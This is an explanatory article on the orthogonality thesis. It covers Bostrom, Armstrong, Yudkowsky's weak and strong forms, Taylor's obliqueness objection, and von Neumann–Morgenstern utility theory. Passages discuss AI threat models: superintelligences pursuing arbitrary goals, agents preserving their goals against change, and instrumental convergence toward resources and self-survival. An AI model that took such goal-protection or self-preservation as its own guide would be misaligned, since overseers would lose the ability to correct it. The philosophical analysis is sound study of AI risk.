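# Are intelligence and final goals orthogonal? Bostrom's thesis, utility functions and money pumps

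## Intelligence, final goals and preferences

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning what an agent ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He thinks a machine of enormous ability could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If he is right, people who build a very capable machine cannot count on its intelligence to make it want decent things. In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor raised an objection based on what an agent needs to have orderly preferences. Her objection draws on economics and computer science as much as on philosophy, and both sides use everyday words like "intelligence" and "goal" in fairly narrow senses.

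### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is the search for steps that would achieve a given aim. A burglar and a detective can be equally good at it. The definition does not include wisdom, kindness or the ability to judge what is worth wanting.

Computer scientists define intelligence in much the same way. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, looked for features that recur across many definitions and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts theirs among the definitions closest to consensus. Like Bostrom's, it doesn't specify the goals, so an agent scores well if it achieves whatever goals it has. Some of the separation between intelligence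 and goals is therefore built into the definition, and a critic who thinks that true intelligence includes knowing what to want is using a different definition. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because skill at achieving goals might still affect which goals an agent has, or whether it has any in a clear sense.

Some other definitions of intelligence include scarcity. One in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. By that definition, an agent with unlimited resources would not need intelligence.

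A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom's everyday example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which people do because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with much else that they want. A taxpayer may file to avoid a fine, and may want to avoid the fine because she is saving up to visit her brother. At some point this chain of reasons ends. If she wants to see her brother for no further reason, seeing him is a final goal, and filing the return and saving the money are instrumental goals.

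Learning often changes an agent's instrumental goals. If the taxpayer finds out that she earns too little to have to file, she drops the form from her plans but keeps her brother in them. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their subgoals routinely in this way, and his thesis concerns only final goals. If clever agents pursue different things from less clever ones, that is evidence against his thesis only if their final goals differ too.

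It can be hard to tell whether a difference in preferences reflects a difference in final goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that goals can be vague, and that some are never stated explicitly, so observers have to infer them from behaviour. Someone who only watched the taxpayer could not rule out that she enjoys filling in forms. With an insect, behaviour is the only evidence available, and it isn't obvious that an insect has a final goal except as a convenient description of what it does.

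### Preferences and lotteries

Economists and philosophers usually work with preferences, which are more exact than goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and ranks one thing against another. An agent strictly prefers tea to coffee if it takes tea to be better, and is indifferent if it takes the two to be equally good. It weakly prefers tea if it takes tea to be at least as good, which covers both cases. Most writers take a few rules to be part of the meaning of these words, for instance that nobody can strictly prefer tea to coffee while also strictly preferring coffee to tea or being indifferent between them.

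An agent that is indifferent between two options judges them equally good, but an agent may also have no view on how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She may lack a common standard for comparing the two losses, which is different from thinking them equally bad. Preferences can also have gaps for more ordinary reasons. Someone who has to pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four. Whether a rational agent may leave such gaps permanently is contested.

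A preference also differs from a choice. A shopper who mistakes salt for sugar and picks it up has chosen salt without preferring it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. The distinction complicates experiments, because experimenters observe choices rather than preferences.

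Agents seldom choose between certain outcomes, so decision theory describes risky options as lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, which calls lotteries "prospects", compares two. One gives an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The other has the same outcomes, but the chance of losing is two thirds. Over many plays, the first earns an average of €5 per play and the second earns nothing, so a person who wants more money will prefer the first. Strictly speaking, the probabilities in a lottery are objective and the agent knows them, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, though these conditions are rarely met outside casinos.

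Lotteries matter to the dispute because a goal stated in words usually doesn't rank them. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible prefers 200 paperclips to 100, but "as many as possible" doesn't settle whether it prefers a sure 100 to a coin flip between none and 250. Two machines with what anyone would call the same goal could answer differently. A single machine could also give inconsistent answers, preferring one lottery to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. An agent has a well-formed goal, more or less, if all its answers to such questions are consistent. The standard test of this is the VNM axioms, a list of conditions that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

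### Two senses of "independent"

Here, two quantities are orthogonal if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so a point can move along one without changing its position on the other. Nearly every point on this graph stands for an agent that could exist. The goal axis is a figure of speech, since goals have no natural order.

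Intelligence and final goals can be orthogonal in Bostrom's sense and still be correlated in the cases that occur. A car maker can paint a car any colour, whatever its engine, so colour and horsepower are orthogonal. If people who buy fast cars tend to like red, colour and horsepower will correlate on the road, and a bystander who sees a red car can reasonably guess that it is fast. The two are still orthogonal, because a customer can order a red car with a weak engine.

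Defenders of the thesis mostly mean the first sense. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article, takes it to be only about which designs are possible, not which ones any researcher would want to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that training a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular. The vocabulary can suggest the other sense, however. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong introduces the thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", but then argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, which is a claim about possibility.

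*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the thesis's name causes a lot of confusion. It describes two informal polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and some people in the first poll may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", but the results still seem to show that readers don't all interpret the thesis the same way.

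This difference determines what counts as evidence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways in which intelligence and goals might turn out to correlate even if every pairing is possible. The most mundane is that nearly all developers want their systems to have goals that humans can live with, and may succeed. A recent attack on the thesis, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), also concerns correlation. It argues that scenarios that assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values are highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve survival and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be true of organisms, and if so, it is evidence against the idea that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated in the minds that evolution has produced. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a mind with some other history could combine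 them differently. Similarly, a proof that a superintelligent sand-counter is possible would provide almost no evidence about how likely anyone is to encounter one.

### Bounded agents and tractable problems

A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory and computing power. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" of the textbooks with a model of rationality that real organisms could achieve. Simon's *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limited knowledge and computational capacity.

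*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates how easily real reasoners fall short of ideal ones. Someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, so an ideal reasoner would give it. Most people would fail, even though they want the £100 just as much, because they can't compute the answer in time. Chess also shows the gap between real and ideal reasoners. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both sides can force a draw. If two ideal players cared only about the result, then before the first move either one would resign or both would agree to a draw.

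It can even be sensible to fall short of the theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, which is a waste if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox.

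Every real agent is bounded, including any future superintelligence. Physics appears to set a minimum duration for a computing step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* puts it at the Planck time, which physicists conjecture to be the shortest measurable interval. A processor that had taken one step per Planck time since the Big Bang would not yet have counted to a number with 250 binary digits. Many processors running in parallel would get further, but no agent has an unlimited supply of them.

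Some problems run into such limits almost at once, and others hardly ever do. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem with n parts, and another takes 2ⁿ. At n = 50, the first takes 2,500 steps and the second takes 1,125,899,906,842,624, as the table in *Complexity* shows. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish the first in a few millionths of a second and the second in 13 days. At n = 60, the first would still take a few millionths of a second, but the second would take more than 36 years, because each extra part doubles the number of steps.

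An agent with opinions on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions faces 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) complete ways the world might be, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls 50 an absurdly small number of questions for a robot to have opinions on. Without some shortcut, the robot would have to store a probability and a value for each of these possible worlds.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows at most polynomially (like n², or n to some other fixed power) with the length n of the problem's description. A number contributes its digit count to that length, rather than its value. A 400-digit number fits in a short paragraph, but trying every smaller number as a divisor takes a number of steps proportional to the number itself. Euclid's method, by contrast, checks whether two such numbers share a factor in at most about 2,000 steps.

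The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a method taking n to the power 1,000 steps counts as tractable under this definition but is useless in practice. It also notes that an intractable problem may be easy in most cases that arise, and that a quick method sometimes gets provably close to the best answer. Intractability rules out a fast method that is exactly right every time, but an agent can still choose well in ordinary cases without one.

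### The dispute

Bostrom holds that an agent at any level of intelligence could have any final goal, with a few weak exceptions (a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complicated goal). Taylor replies that having a well-formed goal itself requires intelligence. Keeping preferences over all lotteries consistent is intractable in a complex environment, so a less intelligent agent will have some preferences that conflict. A very intelligent agent can resolve these conflicts, and it has a reason to, since others could exploit them. Her reply leaves open which goal the agent ends up with, and is as compatible with a consistent paperclip-maker as with a consistent philanthropist. But she doubts that agents low on Bostrom's intelligence axis can have the same kind of well-formed goals as agents at the top.

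## What the orthogonality thesis claims

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom's main argument for the thesis is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. A program that plans delivery routes is a small example. It has a map, a way of proposing routes, a way of predicting how each would turn out, and a rule for scoring the results. If a programmer changes the rule from rewarding speed to rewarding left turns, the program will choose routes with many left turns, though its map and predictions are as good as before. If far more capable minds can work like this, how well an agent plans doesn't determine what its goals are.

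Bostrom claims only that the various pairings of intelligence and goal are possible in principle, and he explains in a footnote that he means logically possible. Engineers might know how to build the intelligent part of a superintelligence and still find it hard to give the machine a particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. One is that a simple mind's memory may be too limited to hold some goals. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may not really have a goal until it is integrated with the agent's decision-making, which could take processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a thermostat with the complete works of Kant on its memory chip has no Kantian goals, because the text has no effect on when the heating comes on. Taylor's objection starts from much the same point, so part of their disagreement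 is about how large this exception is. Bostrom calls the constraints weak, which would be hard to defend if most unintelligent agents turned out to be incapable of having most goals.

Some goals can also undermine an agent's intelligence. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In most cases, though, Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something becomes less likely to bring it about. *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people because he can foresee that he would then murder them. Bostrom lists some situations in which an agent might change its final goals anyway. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if storing that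 part takes more resources than the small chance of using it justifies. None of this contradicts the thesis, which is about which agents can exist, not how they would develop.

Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain. Later in the paper he gives a reason why such lapses might last. If an agent's probabilities break the rules of probability theory, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs slightly inconsistent, and it avoids the effort of correcting them. Bostrom makes this argument about beliefs, but if it also holds for preferences, a superintelligence could have somewhat inconsistent preferences and still fit his thesis.

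### Beliefs that motivate

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Knowing that the soup is hot makes you wait only if you would rather not burn your mouth. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact, including facts about morality, without acquiring a new final goal. This would answer the objection to the orthogonality thesis that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain moral beliefs and would therefore be motivated to act on them.

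Hume's theory is controversial, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it. Even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, so that it kept counting grains of sand despite being motivated to act morally. An agent might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Finally, someone might build a mind so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, in which case a theory about how human beliefs motivate wouldn't apply to it. Bostrom doesn't show that any of these is true, but a critic who relies on motivating beliefs has to rule out all three.

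That requires the strong view that moral knowledge motivates every being that has it. *Orthogonality Thesis* calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and says its contributors know of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who still defends it, though this is mainly evidence about the people they know.

Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this "Future-Tuesday-Indifference" irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent. He could be excellent at predicting and planning, and could use those skills to schedule his unpleasant appointments for Tuesdays.

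Some people who believe in objective moral facts think that a sufficiently good reasoner would notice that the names of days are arbitrary and would drop the indifference. But the man can already know this, so he has no false belief for further thought to correct. Because his preferences change when Tuesday arrives, a clinic could try to charge him to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then charge him again on Tuesday to move it back. If he is as good at planning as Bostrom supposes, he will foresee the second charge and refuse to pay the first.

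Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. Even if they exist and anyone who fully grasps them will necessarily act on them, an agent could lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully and still be superb at planning. *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that refusing to call such an agent intelligent would not make it less powerful.

### Armstrong's defence

In his 2013 defence of the thesis, Armstrong is blunter than Bostrom about the exceptions, writing that "taken literally" the thesis "is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A formal reasoner's Gödel statement is a true statement that the reasoner cannot prove, so the agent can no longer succeed if it becomes that being. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use,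 such as one whose description would fill five planets, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time.

The remaining claim covers only highly intelligent agents. Armstrong thinks he can leave out less intelligent ones because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. But making an agent stupider might not preserve its goal. Damage to a clever sand-counter might produce a stupid sand-counter, or something that pushes sand around for no particular purpose. The second outcome is a real possibility if, as Taylor holds, having a well-formed goal takes intelligence.

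Armstrong and Taylor could both be right about unintelligent agents, because they set different requirements for having a goal. Under Armstrong's informal working definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. A fairly simple agent could meet this definition without being able to rank every lottery consistently.

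Armstrong's argument about highly intelligent agents starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives, about as well as any agent could. No computer can run AIXI, so he uses a thought experiment in which a being with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G tries to design an agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue G. If the being can succeed, such an agent is possible, even though the being itself is not. Someone who denies the thesis must say that for some goal the being would fail, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too.

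Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but he admits that they mostly follow from a single claim, that no efficient agent with goal G could exist in the real world. A critic who already believes in some obstacle to G will expect the designer to run into it. The thought experiment therefore shows how much the critic has to claim, without showing that the critic is wrong.

Armstrong's argument from oracles comes closer to showing how to build such an agent. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If one were connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could query it about the consequences of each option and take the one that best serves G. The pair would then act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. A critic has to claim either that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be good at predicting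 consequences, or that some goals are unavailable even to human-level machines. Armstrong thinks few goals are unavailable to them, since humans want an enormous range of things and will do almost anything at gunpoint. A programmer could build a similar threat into a single machine, using a simple routine that checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system when there is none.

The thesis could still fail for the machines that people are able to build. Armstrong calls this failure "incompleteness" if none of those machines could have goals from certain large categories, and "convergence" if all of them would end up with one of a few goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding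 the hungry. He concedes that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, which alone would refute the thesis.

### The weak and strong forms

*Orthogonality Thesis*, whose main editor is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates two versions of the thesis. Weak orthogonality is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. Strong orthogonality adds that these agents need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and that pairing intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself.

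The argument for both uses a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it makes. People would have to estimate how many paperclips various policies would yield and find one that yields many. Neither task would be especially hard, and people would still take care of necessities such as eating. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two tasks, so it should do at least as well. Some goals are impossible for any agent. For example, no payment would enable people to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form allows for this because it only compares wanting an outcome with being paid to produce it.

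The comparison could break down. A person who makes paperclips for money can admit that paperclips are pointless. If an agent that wanted them for their own sake needed a blind spot to avoid noticing this, and the blind spot made it less intelligent, the strong form would be false. It would also be false if most goals were especially hard for an agent to keep through rounds of self-modification or to build into its successors. The article counts such problems as refutations and says defenders can't treat them as part of the goal's own difficulty. It also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to one version of this worry, in which only some goals can stay stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. The unstable goals might include the human-friendly ones.

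Both forms require only that at least one possible design suits each goal, so a design that suits only some goals isn't a counterexample. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, is one such design. It can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and an engineer couldn't easily make it want large diamonds to exist in the world. One of the article's arguments relies on the number of possible designs. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. This argument would support almost any property equally well, as the article acknowledges. It is useful against the assumption that all minds resemble human ones, but if a kind of mind is impossible, it won't be among the designs, however many there are.

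Researchers have also written exact specifications of agents that optimise whatever goal the user chooses. These agents need enormous computing power. In 2017, the running time of the most recent ones that could also reason about themselves grew roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the statements they considered. According to the article, there is no reason why an agent that protects sentient life could be made efficient but one that makes paperclips could not. That seems right, but it only compares one goal with another, and Taylor's doubt about agents with little computing power applies to both.

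### Diagonality and obliqueness

Taylor restates the strong form as a sum. Write K for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does a given job. Her version is then

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant.

Suppose a planner of a certain ability takes 10 million bits and a description of some goal takes 2,000. The whole agent should then take about 10,002,000 bits, plus a fixed amount to connect the two parts. Taylor expects sums like this to be wrong. A goal that reuses concepts the planner already has would need less code, while a goal expressed in concepts the planner has replaced might need an awkward translation.

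Code length matters to Taylor because it affects how common a kind of agent would be. If someone wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, each extra bit would halve the chance of getting a particular program, so a program ten bits longer would be about a thousand times rarer. AI isn't actually built this way. Her sum also measures code length, while Yudkowsky's article describes how hard an agent has to think. A program that tries every possible plan can be very short and still take longer than the age of the universe to run. If the sum failed, that would therefore count against Taylor's version of the strong form, but less clearly against Yudkowsky's.

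Diagonality, at the other extreme, is the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor formulated it herself, with the philosopher Nick Land's writings in mind, but she rejects it. The usual theories of ideal rationality don't specify an agent's utility function, so two ideally rational agents could want quite different things.

Her own view, obliqueness, is that diagonality and strong orthogonality are both false. Goals change as intelligence increases but don't all become the same, and agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. One of her reasons is the argument from the VNM axioms. She doubts weak orthogonality but doesn't reject it outright. Her rough guess is that goals are three degrees off the diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what question this answers. Without a way to measure the angle, obliqueness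 rules out little more than the two extremes.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, comes closer to diagonality. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip-maker could exist, but argues that it would tend to lose in competition with agents that value intelligence for its own sake. The paperclip-maker would have to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed, and its rivals would not. A defender of orthogonality can answer that the paperclip-maker would also seek intelligence, as a means to its goal. The essay grants this, but replies that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up as its picture of the world changes. It takes more seriously the possibility that an agent with a simple goal wins early and shuts out all competitors. These claims are conjectures, since nobody has observed such contests. The essay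 lists results that would count against it, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence.

### From possible to likely

Some critics complain that advocates of the thesis defend a claim about possibility and then rely on one about likelihood. They say that advocates, when challenged, claim only that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist, but argue about danger as if a future machine's goals were drawn at random from a vast space of goals, only a tiny fraction of which humans can live with. A critic in the thread *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* objects that the thesis is compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI will have bad goals.

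The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't support claims about which are likely. Bostrom's paper makes the two easy to confuse. He writes that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would be no less possible than a benevolent one, and "probably technically easier" to build. The second claim is about likelihood, and it depends on how engineers put goals into machines. A method that made human-like goals easy to instil would undermine that claim but not the thesis.

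Advocates can reply that their forecasts of misalignment (machines with goals that their makers didn't intend) rest on further premises. *Orthogonality Thesis* uses the thesis to support two modest conclusions: that people could build a benevolent AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become benevolent by itself. Bostrom's warning also needs his instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky added the premise that AI might gain capability very rapidly, and gave separate reasons to think the problem would be hard to solve. In these arguments, orthogonality implies only that intelligence wouldn't automatically make a machine decent, so critics of the forecasts have to dispute the other premises. The reply doesn't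 defend anyone who infers directly from "any goal is possible" that "a good goal is improbable".

The versions need quite different evidence to refute them:

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's thesis | More or less any intelligence level can go with more or less any final goal | A wide range of goals that agents at some level could not have, beyond his few exceptions |
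| Armstrong's restricted thesis | Highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal of manageable complexity that doesn't refer to their own intelligence | A large category of such goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Weak orthogonality | Arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist | A tractable goal that no agent above some level of intelligence could have |
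| Strong orthogonality | Pairing intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond the goal's own | A goal that agents could pursue well for pay, but could not want for its own sake without extra computation or some defect |
| Taylor's sum | An agent's code is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal | Pairings whose shortest program is much longer or shorter than the sum |
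| Diagonality | Final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases | Agents whose final goals stay far apart however intelligent they become |
| Obliqueness | Strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false, and agents don't split neatly into beliefs and values | Proof of either rival, or evidence that intelligent agents generally do split this way |
| No correlation | An agent's intelligence is no guide to its likely goals | Evidence that some goals are more common among more intelligent agents |

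## Whether a goal can be written as a utility function

A goal stated in words, such as counting grains of sand, usually doesn't rank lotteries (gambles over outcomes), but a utility function does. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences can be represented this way.

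### The four axioms

Here pX + (1 − p)Z means the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z can be outcomes or further lotteries. The examples of broken axioms below come from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosophical defence of all four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both, in which case it is indifferent. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange violates this axiom. She neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, an attitude Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. If she were indifferent, a slight bruise on the apple would be enough to make her prefer the orange, but with a preferential gap she may still have no preference.

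Transitivity requires an agent who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, to also weakly prefer X to Z. Consider a coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not a difference of one. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she has a sweet tooth and can taste that three lumps are sweeter than one, so she also prefers three to one, which makes her preferences a cycle.

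Independence requires that if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it also strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of something else into both options should not change the preference. Suppose a woman prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million, because she now risks getting nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each, so her preferences violate independence.

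Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between X and Z is worse than Y. A person breaks this axiom if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

According to the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

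A little algebra shows why no such function fits the woman with the two money lotteries. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference requires u($1M) to be more than half of u($3M). Her second requires a third of u($3M) to be more than two thirds of u($1M), so u($1M) must be less than half of u($3M). No numbers satisfy both conditions. Her caution in the first choice fits any function that puts $1 million more than halfway from nothing to $3 million, but under any such function she would also prefer the more cautious option in the second choice, and she doesn't.

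### Measuring a utility function

Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and likes cherries best, then bananas, then apples. An experimenter can assign the apple a utility of 0 and the cherry a utility of 1. She then offers the agent a choice between a sure banana and a lottery that yields a cherry with probability p and otherwise an apple. She adjusts p until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.7, the banana's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

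The experimenter can now predict choices she hasn't observed. A 50/50 gamble between a cherry and an apple has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent will take a sure banana instead. The agent considers a banana exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of a cherry, so it should be willing to swap one for the other inside a gamble. An even chance of a banana or an apple is therefore equivalent to a 0.35 chance of a cherry, and the agent will prefer a 0.4 chance of a cherry.

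The usual proof of the theorem, for a finite number of outcomes, repeats this swap. It replaces each outcome in a lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, until only those two are left. The agent then prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of the best outcome. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists for every outcome, and independence guarantees that swapping it in doesn't affect the agent's preferences.

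The experimenter chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily. If she had put the apple at 32 and the cherry at 212, the banana would be at 158, and her predictions would be the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zero points and units but measure the same temperatures. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function represents them in this way. The banana is 70% of the way from the apple to the cherry on every such scale, but it makes no sense to call a cherry twice as good as something else, or to compare one agent's 0.7 with another's.

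The number also combines how much an agent enjoys something with its attitude to risk, which people usually think of separately. An agent may value a banana at 0.7 because it enjoys bananas almost as much as cherries, or because it enjoys them only moderately but dislikes gambling. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both predict the same choices.

### Preferences and mechanism

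An agent can satisfy the axioms without storing any of these numbers or multiplying anything. One fruit-picking machine might compute expected utilities, while another follows the rule "take the banana unless the chance of a cherry is above 0.7". If they only ever had to choose between a banana and a chance of a cherry, they would choose alike, and the same utility function would describe both machines' preferences, even though only the first uses it to choose.

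Gustafsson argues that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if the agent were to compare them. On this view, an agent can have complete preferences without storing an opinion on every pair of lotteries, which no finite mind could do. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which stores a small procedure for adding numbers rather than a list of every sum.

However, computational limits restrict which agents the theorem can describe. Economists since Savage have usually defended utility theory by saying that people choose "as if" they maximised expected utility, whatever happens in their heads. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, call this a false defence, because an agent whose choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem has somehow solved that problem. A simple rule can replace the calculation only if it leads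 to the same choices, and rules that do so for three kinds of fruit may not exist for all the situations an agent could face.

### Goals that do not fit

A man who won't accept any risk of death for an extra candy bar is following a strict priority rule, which no utility function can express. Suppose death has a utility of 0 and two candy bars have a utility of 1. One candy bar must then fall strictly between them, say at 0.999999. A lottery with a one-in-two-million chance of death, and otherwise two bars, has an expected utility of 0.9999995. Maximizing expected utility would therefore mean choosing the lottery over a single bar, which his rule forbids. Moving the single bar closer to 1 makes the acceptable risk smaller but never reduces it to zero.

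Such a man still has a goal. We can describe his preferences exactly by giving each option two numbers, the chance of death and the expected enjoyment of candy, and comparing options the way a dictionary orders words. The first number decides, and the second matters only if there is a tie. These preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity. But they lead to strange behaviour in practice. Two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death, so the second number almost never affects the choice. A robot that put safety strictly before saving electricity, for example, would use any amount of electricity to reduce a risk by one part in a trillion.

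Preferential gaps can also be described precisely. The woman with the apple and the orange might have two utility functions, one for sweetness and one for freshness, and prefer one fruit to another only when it scores higher on both. She will then have definite preferences about many pairs and none about others. Whether agents can keep such gaps without being worse off is disputed, but it's clear enough what such an agent wants. Combining the two functions, for example by averaging them, would close the gaps but attribute to her preferences she doesn't have.

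Cyclic preferences are a bigger problem. A utility function that fit the coffee drinker's preferences would have to give one lump of sugar a higher number than two, two a higher number than three, and three a higher number than one, which is impossible. Using several functions, whether ranked by priority or required to agree, doesn't help. She has no favourite amount of sugar overall, since for each amount there is another she prefers.

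The lack of a utility function can mean different things. An agent with a strict priority has a clear goal in a form that the theorem excludes, while an agent with cyclic preferences has, at least within the cycle, no goal that could determine where it should stop. Anyone who argues that unintelligent agents lack well-formed goals because they break the axioms has to show which axioms they break.

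### When any behaviour fits

The utility function for fruit was informative because it ruled out some preferences. An agent that valued a banana at 0.7, for example, could not prefer the 50/50 gamble. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that the mere existence of a utility function rules out no behaviour over time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that a function ranking an agent's exact history above all others will fit whatever the agent has done. A stopped clock that shows ten past four all year maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does so and 0 to all others.

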